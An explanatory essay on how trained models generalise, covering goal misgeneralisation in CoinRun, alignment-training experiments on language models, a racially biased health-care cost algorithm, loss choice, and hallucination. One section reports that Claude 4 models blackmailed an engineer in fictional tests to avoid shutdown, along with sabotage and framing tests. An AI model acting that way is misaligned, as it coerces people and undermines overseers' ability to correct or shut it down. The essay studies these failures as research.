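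The guarantee fails if the training inputs leave out some directions. For example, if a network has one input variable and it is never negative in training, the functions x and |x| agree on all the training data, and two ReLUs can compute either one.

### Functions that agree on every training input

Universal approximation theorems can't distinguish x from |x| in this situation, because they guarantee closeness only on a bounded region or on average under μ. Hornik and colleagues call two functions μ-equivalent if they give the same output with probability 1 under μ, and treat such functions as the same. If μ produces only positive numbers, x and |x| are μ-equivalent, so the distance between them is zero even though they differ by 2 at x = −1.

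A network that works both in training and in use may still exist. The theorems hold for any input distribution, including an equal mixture of the training distribution μ and the distribution ν that inputs follow in use. Some network is close to the intended function on that mixture, and its mean squared error under ν is at most twice its mean squared error on the mixture. But if all the training examples come from μ, they give no reason to prefer this network to others that fit them equally well.

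### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this problem used CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends early if the character hits an obstacle or 1,000 steps pass. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

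Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network receives a reward for results instead of a label for each input. Their system had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted how much reward was still to come. Training made the actor more likely to repeat moves that led to more reward than the critic had predicted. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

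After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, it still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as getting stuck or running into an enemy.

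The score alone can hide this failure. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, since an agent running right often hits the coin on its way. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the standard agent may only have done better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

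### What a few varied levels changed

On the training levels, running right and going for the coin earn the same reward. More levels of the same kind, a larger network or better optimisation would not distinguish the two behaviours. The reward was also correct, because it came from the coin rather than the wall. All four errors in the bound can therefore be zero under μ while the learned function is far from the intended one under ν.

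Varying the coin's position in training separates going for the coin from running right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the moved coin far more often, and higher shares helped further. If an agent that runs right misses about 45% of randomly placed coins, as the baseline in *CoinRun* did, it loses the reward in only about 0.9% of all training levels, which was enough to change which behaviour the agent learned.

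The varied levels don't have to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide, and it did so until the region was quite large.

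The researchers suggest that agents learn such substitutes when these are easier to learn than the real goal. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different substitutes. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change those values. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The system had learned the skills needed to get the reward, but neither part had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

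In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Here the training data don't even determine which choice is correct, because the designers might have meant "yellow things" or "lines". If they meant lines, they needed to show the agent lines of other colours during training.

### Newer evidence from language models

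CoinRun, now a historical example, showed that goal misgeneralisation can happen in small networks trained from scratch on one game. Current language models learn from a vast range of text before anyone trains them to behave well, so their failures may be different.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 language models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In these tests the models worked as agents with tools such as email, but nearly all of their training to avoid harm had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this training had left a gap, where the models fell back on expectations about AI from their original training text.

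They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes:

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
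| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations in which the AI never had to act, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the tests. They also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit. Training on the test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

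In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They believe that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps it generalise, though they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

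Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give an example similar to the yellow line in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a small language model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese data fitted both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each model learned.

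The same method reduced harmful actions by agents from 68% to 5% in one larger model and from 54% to 7% in another. Using only the documents, or only the examples of good behaviour, reduced them far less.

Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both on mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in more realistic chats. In tests where they acted as agents, both scored about the same as a model trained on neither set. On one chat test, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved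 AIs.

These experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. OpenAI used scenarios about AIs in general and deliberately left out safety training, while the Anthropic researchers combined documents about the principles a particular model should follow with examples of good behaviour. The difference in results may come from the documents, the later training or both. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

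Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The effects of training can therefore carry over to new situations, but how far depends on the data and on any later training. Researchers have to measure this in each case, because no approximation theorem predicts it.

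### Davis and Yudkowsky on losses and goals

The same question lies behind a dispute about what minimising a loss tells us about a system's goals. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal to humanity. One was that even very thorough training on an exact loss function doesn't produce a system that represents that function internally and keeps pursuing it in new environments. His example was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly pursue other things. On this view, people planning for safe AI can't assume that a system will adopt the loss as its goal.

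The programmer Zack Davis agreed in 2024 that training doesn't create such a representation, but asked why anyone would want one. A straight line fitted by minimising squared error doesn't contain the idea of minimising squared error. The loss determines how the line depends on the data, but it doesn't determine a line without data. Davis recommended thinking about how a network interpolates its training data instead of imagining a creature that might disobey its trainers.

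Davis accepted that networks could do harm. A system trained to find actions that raise a bank balance would learn to steal if theft raised the balance, and it would be generalising as expected. Davis also accepted that a network might come to contain an agent with its own goals, but thought it more likely that people would deliberately build agents with networks as components.

One reply argued that Davis and Yudkowsky were using the word "loss" differently. If the word means the loss together with the training data, then reaching the lowest possible loss determines how well a system behaves on the training distribution, whatever happens inside it. Outside that distribution, it does not determine what the system does, and people have to rely on the system's inductive bias.

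Others objected to the phrase "function approximator". Gwern Branwen argued that it excludes nothing, since functions can also represent optimisation algorithms and agents. Another reader suggested that training might produce these, because looking ahead is so useful in games like chess that a network trained to play well may learn to search through possible moves. A third pointed out that any prediction about new inputs requires a notion of which functions are simple for gradient descent, and that nobody has a satisfactory one, as the case of parity shows.

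CoinRun supports Yudkowsky's narrower claim. The agent had the right reward and learned to earn it in training, but did not pursue it when the coin was placed elsewhere. The result also fits Davis's account, since the coin and the right-hand end always occurred together in the training data. But inspecting the data isn't always enough to predict what a network will do. A yellow line has both a colour and a shape, and only an experiment showed that the agent would follow the colour. In the cheese-preference case, the outcome of training on identical examples depended on documents the models had been trained on earlier.

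We can't infer from either argument how likely dangerous goals are. A system need not adopt its loss as a goal, but that doesn't settle what it will do instead. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* changed behaviour in the intended direction in a very different setting. A network that interpolates its data might also do so by searching for ways to reach a goal. Low loss is evidence about behaviour on inputs like those in training, so claims about behaviour in new situations need evidence from such situations.

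### Landgrebe and Smith on environments that change

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that real environments change too much for any machine to reach human-level intelligence. They first respond to the claim that the universal approximation theorem shows a machine can reach it. They point out that the theorem proves a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. They add that it applies to a fixed function on a bounded region, while real environments are open and shifting, and that it assumes a stable target function exists. They conclude that the theorem settles whether networks can represent the function, but not whether anyone can learn or even specify it.

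This is a sound reply to anyone who relies on the theorem alone, but it overstates the importance of the restriction to a bounded region. A language model accepts sequences of limited length from a fixed list of tokens, so its set of possible inputs is finite and stays the same even when their probabilities change. As the mixture of μ and ν showed, one network can suit both the old and the new probabilities. It is hard to find that network with data from before the change.

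Landgrebe and Smith also base their claim of impossibility on an argument about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one history equals the average over all possible histories. They take an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth over all possible players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the starting wealth, while a typical player has about 0.5% of their starting wealth left. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, that past data therefore never adequately represent the future, and that no mathematical model can capture such systems as a whole.

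But the gamble is easy to learn. Its rule never changes, and a simple program given data from a few hundred rounds could estimate the two multipliers and predict that most players will lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith say the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to learn.

A network with low training error may still have low error after the distribution shifts, but this is no longer guaranteed. ReLU networks can provably learn linear functions far outside their training range, and agents trained with coins in one fifth of the level found them in the rest. A fixed function can also respond to a changing situation if its input includes the history. For example, a language model that receives the whole conversation can change its answers as the speaker's intentions change, without any change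 to its weights.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain is a physical system and that it copes with non-ergodic processes, so they need to show that training can't produce a machine with the same ability. They argue that nobody could obtain the equations and initial state for the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. This is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but training a network instead requires enough informative examples and a suitable inductive bias, and they don't prove that these are unobtainable.

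Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what current systems can do. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty benchmarks can't prove human-level AI impossible, and that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review their output carefully.

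Their one prediction that can be tested on current systems is that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. The agents of Chen and colleagues, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had to propose training methods, run experiments and respond to results that did not exist when the agents were trained. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' success contradicts the prediction, but it doesn't establish that machines can match every human ability, because the agents worked on problems with clear scores.

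## A health-care algorithm trained to predict cost instead of need

In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent failed only when the levels changed. If the label is wrong, a system can fail even on inputs like those in training. The best-documented case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, and linked them to patients' medical records.

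### The programme and its label

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex health needs additional help, such as dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Because they can't observe that benefit in advance, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they use software to predict who those patients are. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

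The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The health system in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

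In the notation of the first section, the intended function I is a patient's expected health need, given the claims, and the training target T is the expected cost. Neither depends on whether the software is a neural network.

Cost was an understandable choice because insurance claims record it for everyone, sicker people cost more on average, and the programme is partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

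### Equal scores and unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm's score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

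Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol.

The two findings are compatible because Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. Their average cost was higher, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients, but they also had more active chronic conditions, 1.90 against 1.20. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health-care system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction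 of cost will understate the needs of Black patients.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but the simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, which would not be available to any algorithm in advance, so a retrained algorithm would probably produce a smaller increase.

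Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### The same data with another label

The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way on two thirds of their data, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score, in the remaining third of the data:

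| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at finding what its own label measured. The one trained on chronic conditions captured 41% more of those conditions than the one trained on total cost, and it nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It captured about a quarter less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost, which these programmes mainly try to prevent.

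The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, but kept the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

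Press reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost", but called the researchers' conclusions and the health system's use of the model "misleading", because the cost prediction was meant to be only one of many pieces of information. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Fox 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

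Optum had a point about the model, but not about its use. The size of the specification error depends on what people use the model for. When an insurer uses it to forecast next year's bills, I is expected cost and the error is close to zero. When a hospital uses it with the same weights to find the sickest patients, the error is large.

### Squared loss and the average label

With squared loss, the training target is the average label at each input. To see why, fix an input x, and let m be the average label Y among all cases with that input. For any prediction p,

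p − Y = (p − m) + (m − Y).

Squaring the right side gives (p − m)², (m − Y)² and the cross term 2(p − m)(m − Y). The cross term averages to zero, because p − m is a fixed number and m − Y averages to zero. Therefore

average of (p − Y)² = (p − m)² + variance of Y at x.

The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the loss is lowest when p = m. Because T may be any function at all, it can take the best value at every input separately, so T(x) is the average label at x, which statisticians call the conditional mean. Averaging the equation over all inputs gives

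expected loss of f = ‖f − T‖² + average variance of the labels.

This also proves the statement in the first section that a function's expected loss exceeds T's by the squared distance between them.

If the label is cost, a larger network, more data and better optimisation can all bring the learned function closer to expected cost, but they don't correct the mistake of predicting cost instead of need.

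Suppose two equally common kinds of patient are equally sick, but one kind sees doctors less often. Next year, that kind will cost $8,199 on average and the other $10,000. A network too small to distinguish their records predicts about $9,100 for both, so it correctly ranks them as equally in need. A larger network predicts both costs correctly and therefore ranks the patients who get less care lower.

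### Three losses, three functions

The labels alone don't determine T, because it also depends on the loss. Suppose that, among patients with identical records, nine in ten have a cost of 0 next year and one in ten has a cost of 100, in thousands of dollars. The absolute loss is the size of the error without squaring. The loss for the 95th percentile multiplies the size of the error by 0.95 if the prediction is too low and by 0.05 if it is too high. The expected losses of three predictions are:

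| Loss | Predict 0 | Predict 10 | Predict 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1,000 | **900** | 9,000 |
| Absolute | **10** | 18 | 90 |
| 95th percentile | 9.5 | 9.0 | **4.5** |

The figures in bold are the lowest possible for any prediction. Predicting the mean minimizes squared loss, predicting the median minimizes absolute loss, and predicting a value that the cost exceeds at most 5% of the time minimizes the third loss. A very large network with unlimited data would learn to predict 10, 0 or 100 for these patients, depending on the one line of the training program that sets the loss.

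All three answers are right for some purpose. An insurer with a thousand such patients should budget for 10 each, since the total will be close to 10,000. Someone who wants to be exactly right as often as possible should say 0. A patient who wants savings that will almost certainly cover the bill needs 100.

The choice of loss can also change which group ranks higher. Suppose a second group of patients always costs exactly 5. The first group's predicted cost is 10 under squared loss, which ranks it above the second group, but 0 under absolute loss, which ranks it below.

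Rescaling the labels has a similar effect. Analysts often predict the logarithm of (cost + 1) because a few patients have very large bills. With squared loss on that scale, the best prediction for the first group is about 0.59 when converted back to cost, so the first group again ranks below the second.

The third claim on Shalizi's list, that the true function has the lowest expected loss, therefore holds only for some loss functions, which statisticians call Fisher consistent. If the "true function" means the expected cost, squared loss is Fisher consistent, but absolute loss generally isn't.

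### When a more flexible family does worse

A family that is too small to fit the labels' mistakes can sometimes beat a larger one, as the straight lines in the first section did. A second example shows what happens in between. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the intended function be I(x) = x, and let the labels follow

T(x) = x + 0.3 cos(2πx).

The labels are too high near both ends and too low in the middle. Over the whole interval, the cosine averages to zero and is uncorrelated with x, so tilting or shifting a line can't help to fit it. The best straight line is therefore exactly x. The table gives the average distance from the best member of each family to T and to I:

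| Family | Distance to T | Distance to I |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.358 | 0.289 |
| Straight lines | 0.212 | 0 |
| Parabolas | 0.059 | 0.204 |
| Very wide networks | almost 0 | 0.212 |

The distance to T, and therefore the loss, falls at every step, but the distance to I falls to zero and then rises. A parabola reproduces over 90% of the cosine's mean square. A universal approximator reproduces all of it, so its final distance from I is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21.

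A small family doesn't protect against every mistake. If the labels follow x + 0.3 instead, the best straight line is x + 0.3, and a very wide network approaches the same function. Both are wrong by 0.3 everywhere. A restriction helps only if the family can't express the mistake but can still express the intended function.

Something similar happens with real inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to resemble the original records. One model had 128 inputs describing current health, and the other had 150, including past costs and demographic details. However many places the programme had, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also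 selected more Black patients.

The larger model could have ignored its 22 extra inputs and made the same predictions as the smaller one. It used them because they help to predict cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove an identity that shows when this does harm. Let p be the best prediction of the label without the extra inputs, q the best prediction with them, and Y the true outcome, on the same scale as the label. Then

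average of (q − Y)² − average of (p − Y)² = average of (q − p)² − 2K,

where K is the average covariance between q and Y among people whose other inputs are the same. The term (q − p)² averages to exactly the amount by which the extra inputs reduce the squared error on the label. The more they help with the label, the more they have to reveal about the true outcome to be worth including. If K is zero or negative and the inputs change the prediction at all, they make it worse.

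The paper's simplest example concerns crime. Courts want to know who will offend again, but the data record only who gets arrested again. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there, but is still more likely to be arrested in future. In one version of the paper's model, where the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and all quantities have a variance of 1, adding the neighbourhood as a predictor reduces the mean squared error on arrests from 0.95 to 0.84. But it raises the error on actual behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone.

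These results are about choosing inputs and don't show that small models are safer in general. In the same paper, the extra input helps when heavily policed areas have sufficiently more crime among people of the same age and arrest record. The arrest data can't show whether crime differs by that much.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Wrong labels do little lasting harm if their errors average to zero at every input. The average label is then still right, so T equals I, and the errors only add to the variance term in the expected loss. They slow learning, and a network can memorise them, as the experiments with random labels showed. But with enough data and a suitable method, their effect disappears.

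A systematic error stays. If the labels at some input are wrong by b on average and vary around that average with standard deviation s, then the mean squared error of an average of N labels is

b² + s²/N.

Suppose that costs understate the needs of some patients by $1,801, and that costs among similar patients have a standard deviation of $20,000. If need is estimated from the average cost of 100 such patients, the random error is typically $2,000, slightly larger than the systematic error. With a million patients, the random error is typically only $20, but the systematic error is still $1,801.

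"Random" has to be read strictly here. If a fifth of all yes/no labels, chosen by chance, are flipped, the average label is 0.8 where the right answer is always 1 and 0.2 where it is always 0. With squared loss, the network learns these averages, which round to the right answers but are wrong as probabilities. The result also depends on the loss. In the example with costs of 0 and 100, the costs vary around 10 with an average deviation of zero, but absolute loss leads the network to predict 0.

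Label noise that is unrelated to the inputs is fairly harmless, even if it doesn't average to zero. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label is the true outcome plus noise of this kind, extra inputs never make the best prediction worse. If the noise averages 2, every prediction is too high by 2, but the ranking of patients stays the same.

Errors in medical labels are often related to the inputs. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and make more errors on darker skin. A model trained on their readings could delay changes to a ventilator for Black patients. Blood oxygen, unlike cost, is the right quantity to predict, but it is measured badly. In both cases, training fits the model to the recorded number.

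### Information from outside the training data

The training loss can't reveal a systematic error in the labels, because the loss is computed only from the inputs, the labels and the network's predictions. Suppose one team wants x and another wants x + 0.3 cos(2πx), but both have labels that follow the second function. Their training runs can be identical, with the same loss at every step and the same results on held-out labels, even though only the second team ends up with the function it wanted. No calculation on the labels alone can distinguish the two cases.

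Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the scores with the diagnoses and test results in patients' records. Such a check needs far fewer cases than training does. If the number of chronic conditions has a standard deviation of 3, then with 100 Black and 100 white patients at the same score, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.42, so the actual gap of one condition would usually be noticeable. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a small group when collecting it for everyone would cost too much.

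A prediction can also be accurate on average but wrong for particular groups. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, again using the synthetic data. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, against 1.36 observed, but this match is weak evidence of accuracy because the conversion was fitted to the observed numbers. They then divided the cases into five groups with similar medical histories. In the sickest group, a third of the total, the prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions. In the other four, it was too high by between 0.19 and 0.72. For the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, the prediction was 4.3 conditions, against 7.7 observed.

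Modenesi and colleagues also separated two sources of the racial gap. The sickest group, where the score was too low for both races, contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients' records. There was a further gap between Black and white patients within that group. They also trained two models of the same type on the same inputs, one to predict cost and the other to predict chronic conditions. The cost model was wrong in the same places as the commercial score. For the chronic-conditions model, the audit found no error in any of the five groups and ruled out average errors of more than 0.25 conditions.

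Other researchers have tried to make such checks routine. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a 2026 paper, argues that comparing predictions with clinical data for each group would have exposed the problem before anyone used the algorithm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares possible labels using a metric called AEquity. Among the patients at highest predicted risk, the metric differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among patients at lower risk, it differed for every label, so the metric doesn't always identify a better label.

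A second measurement can also have systematic errors. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have an undiagnosed chronic condition. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts diabetes from age, race and body mass index, with a doctor's diagnosis as the label. Its scores understate the true risk of diabetes for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In the care management study, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so the number of recorded conditions probably understates the gap in health. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are useful because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although they still require a visit.

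These checks are possible only after someone decides what the algorithm should predict. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from Chicago Booth's Center for Applied AI, advises organisations to write down the ideal target before they work with the data. For care management, that target is arguably how much each patient would gain from the programme, rather than cost or illness. The number of chronic conditions is closer to that target than cost is, but only if the sickest patients benefit most. Testing that assumption would require enrolling some patients at random and comparing their health with that of similar patients who were not enrolled.

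## Language models trained on human text and human ratings

Language models are trained in several stages, each with its own data and therefore its own training target, whereas the health-care algorithm had one label and one loss. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of ChatGPT's training. OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to predict text and trains it on good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they score well on a set of reward signals. A signal can come from a program that tests computer code, for example, or from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people will prefer.

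| Stage | Training data | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | books, websites and other text | the probability of each next token in that text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | sample answers | the probability of each next token in those answers |
| Reward modelling | choices between two responses | scores that match how often people choose each response |
| Reinforcement learning | scores for the model's own responses | the responses with the highest average score |

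Transformers are universal approximators, so a large enough one can come close to any of these targets. Truth and helpfulness affect the targets only through the data.

### Next-word prediction

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In practice, the model gives a probability for each possible next token based on the preceding tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

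Fix a context. Let p(w) be the probability that token w follows it in the training text, and q(w) the probability that the model gives to w. The expected loss is a sum over all tokens, which splits into two parts:

−Σ p(w) ln q(w) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)).

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1 and so

Σ p(w) ln(q(w)/p(w)) ≤ Σ (q(w) − p(w)) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

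Equality holds only if q(w) = p(w) for every token. The training target is therefore the conditional distribution of the text, including the errors in the text, much as the target under squared loss is the average label.

For example, suppose the context is the question "What happens if you smash a mirror?" In the training text, 60% of the answers are "seven years of bad luck" and 40% are "it breaks". If we treat each answer as a single token, a model that gives these same probabilities has an expected loss of 0.67. A model that gives the true answer, "it breaks", a probability of 99% has an expected loss of 2.77.

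Sampling from the first model gives the superstition 60% of the time, while taking its most probable answer gives it every time.

The target also depends on context. The same question would have a different distribution of answers in a physics textbook, so the text around a question can make a model's answer more or less accurate.

### TruthfulQA and the models of 2021

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. They tested an initial set on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them.

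An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false claims, so "No comment" counted. With a prompt that encouraged accuracy, the largest GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, the best result of any model tested, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94%. The model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you get seven years of bad luck.

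Small models had an advantage because vague answers counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give vague answers, although no model did significantly better than guessing on that version. Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong could have biased the test against it, but the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, and the questions weren't selected based on their answers. Lin and colleagues also made ordinary trivia questions by changing one to three words in each original question. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the result.

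Lin and colleagues contrast misconceptions with arithmetic errors. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643. The model had not learned its training distribution well enough, so this error is part of the distance between the learned function and the training target, and a larger model should do better. The superstition about mirrors is specification error, because it is common in the training text and a model that fits the text better is more likely to repeat it.

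The finding about size comes from 2021 models trained mainly to predict text. Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve truthfulness more than size. Several models released soon afterwards, including one that OpenAI trained on human ratings, did better on the test but still fell well short of the person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which training on ratings from people or other AI models reduced misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

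### False answers from true text

Kalai and colleagues show that base models would produce falsehoods even if their training text contained none. Suppose the text always gives a date when it mentions someone's birthday, and a particular person's birthday never appears. A model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Moving some probability to "I don't know" would increase the loss, because the text never contains that answer. The date the model produces then has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

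How often a base model gets facts wrong depends on how much the training text leaves out. A method from Alan Turing estimates the share of unseen facts from the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Cross-entropy training pushes models towards calibration. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly.

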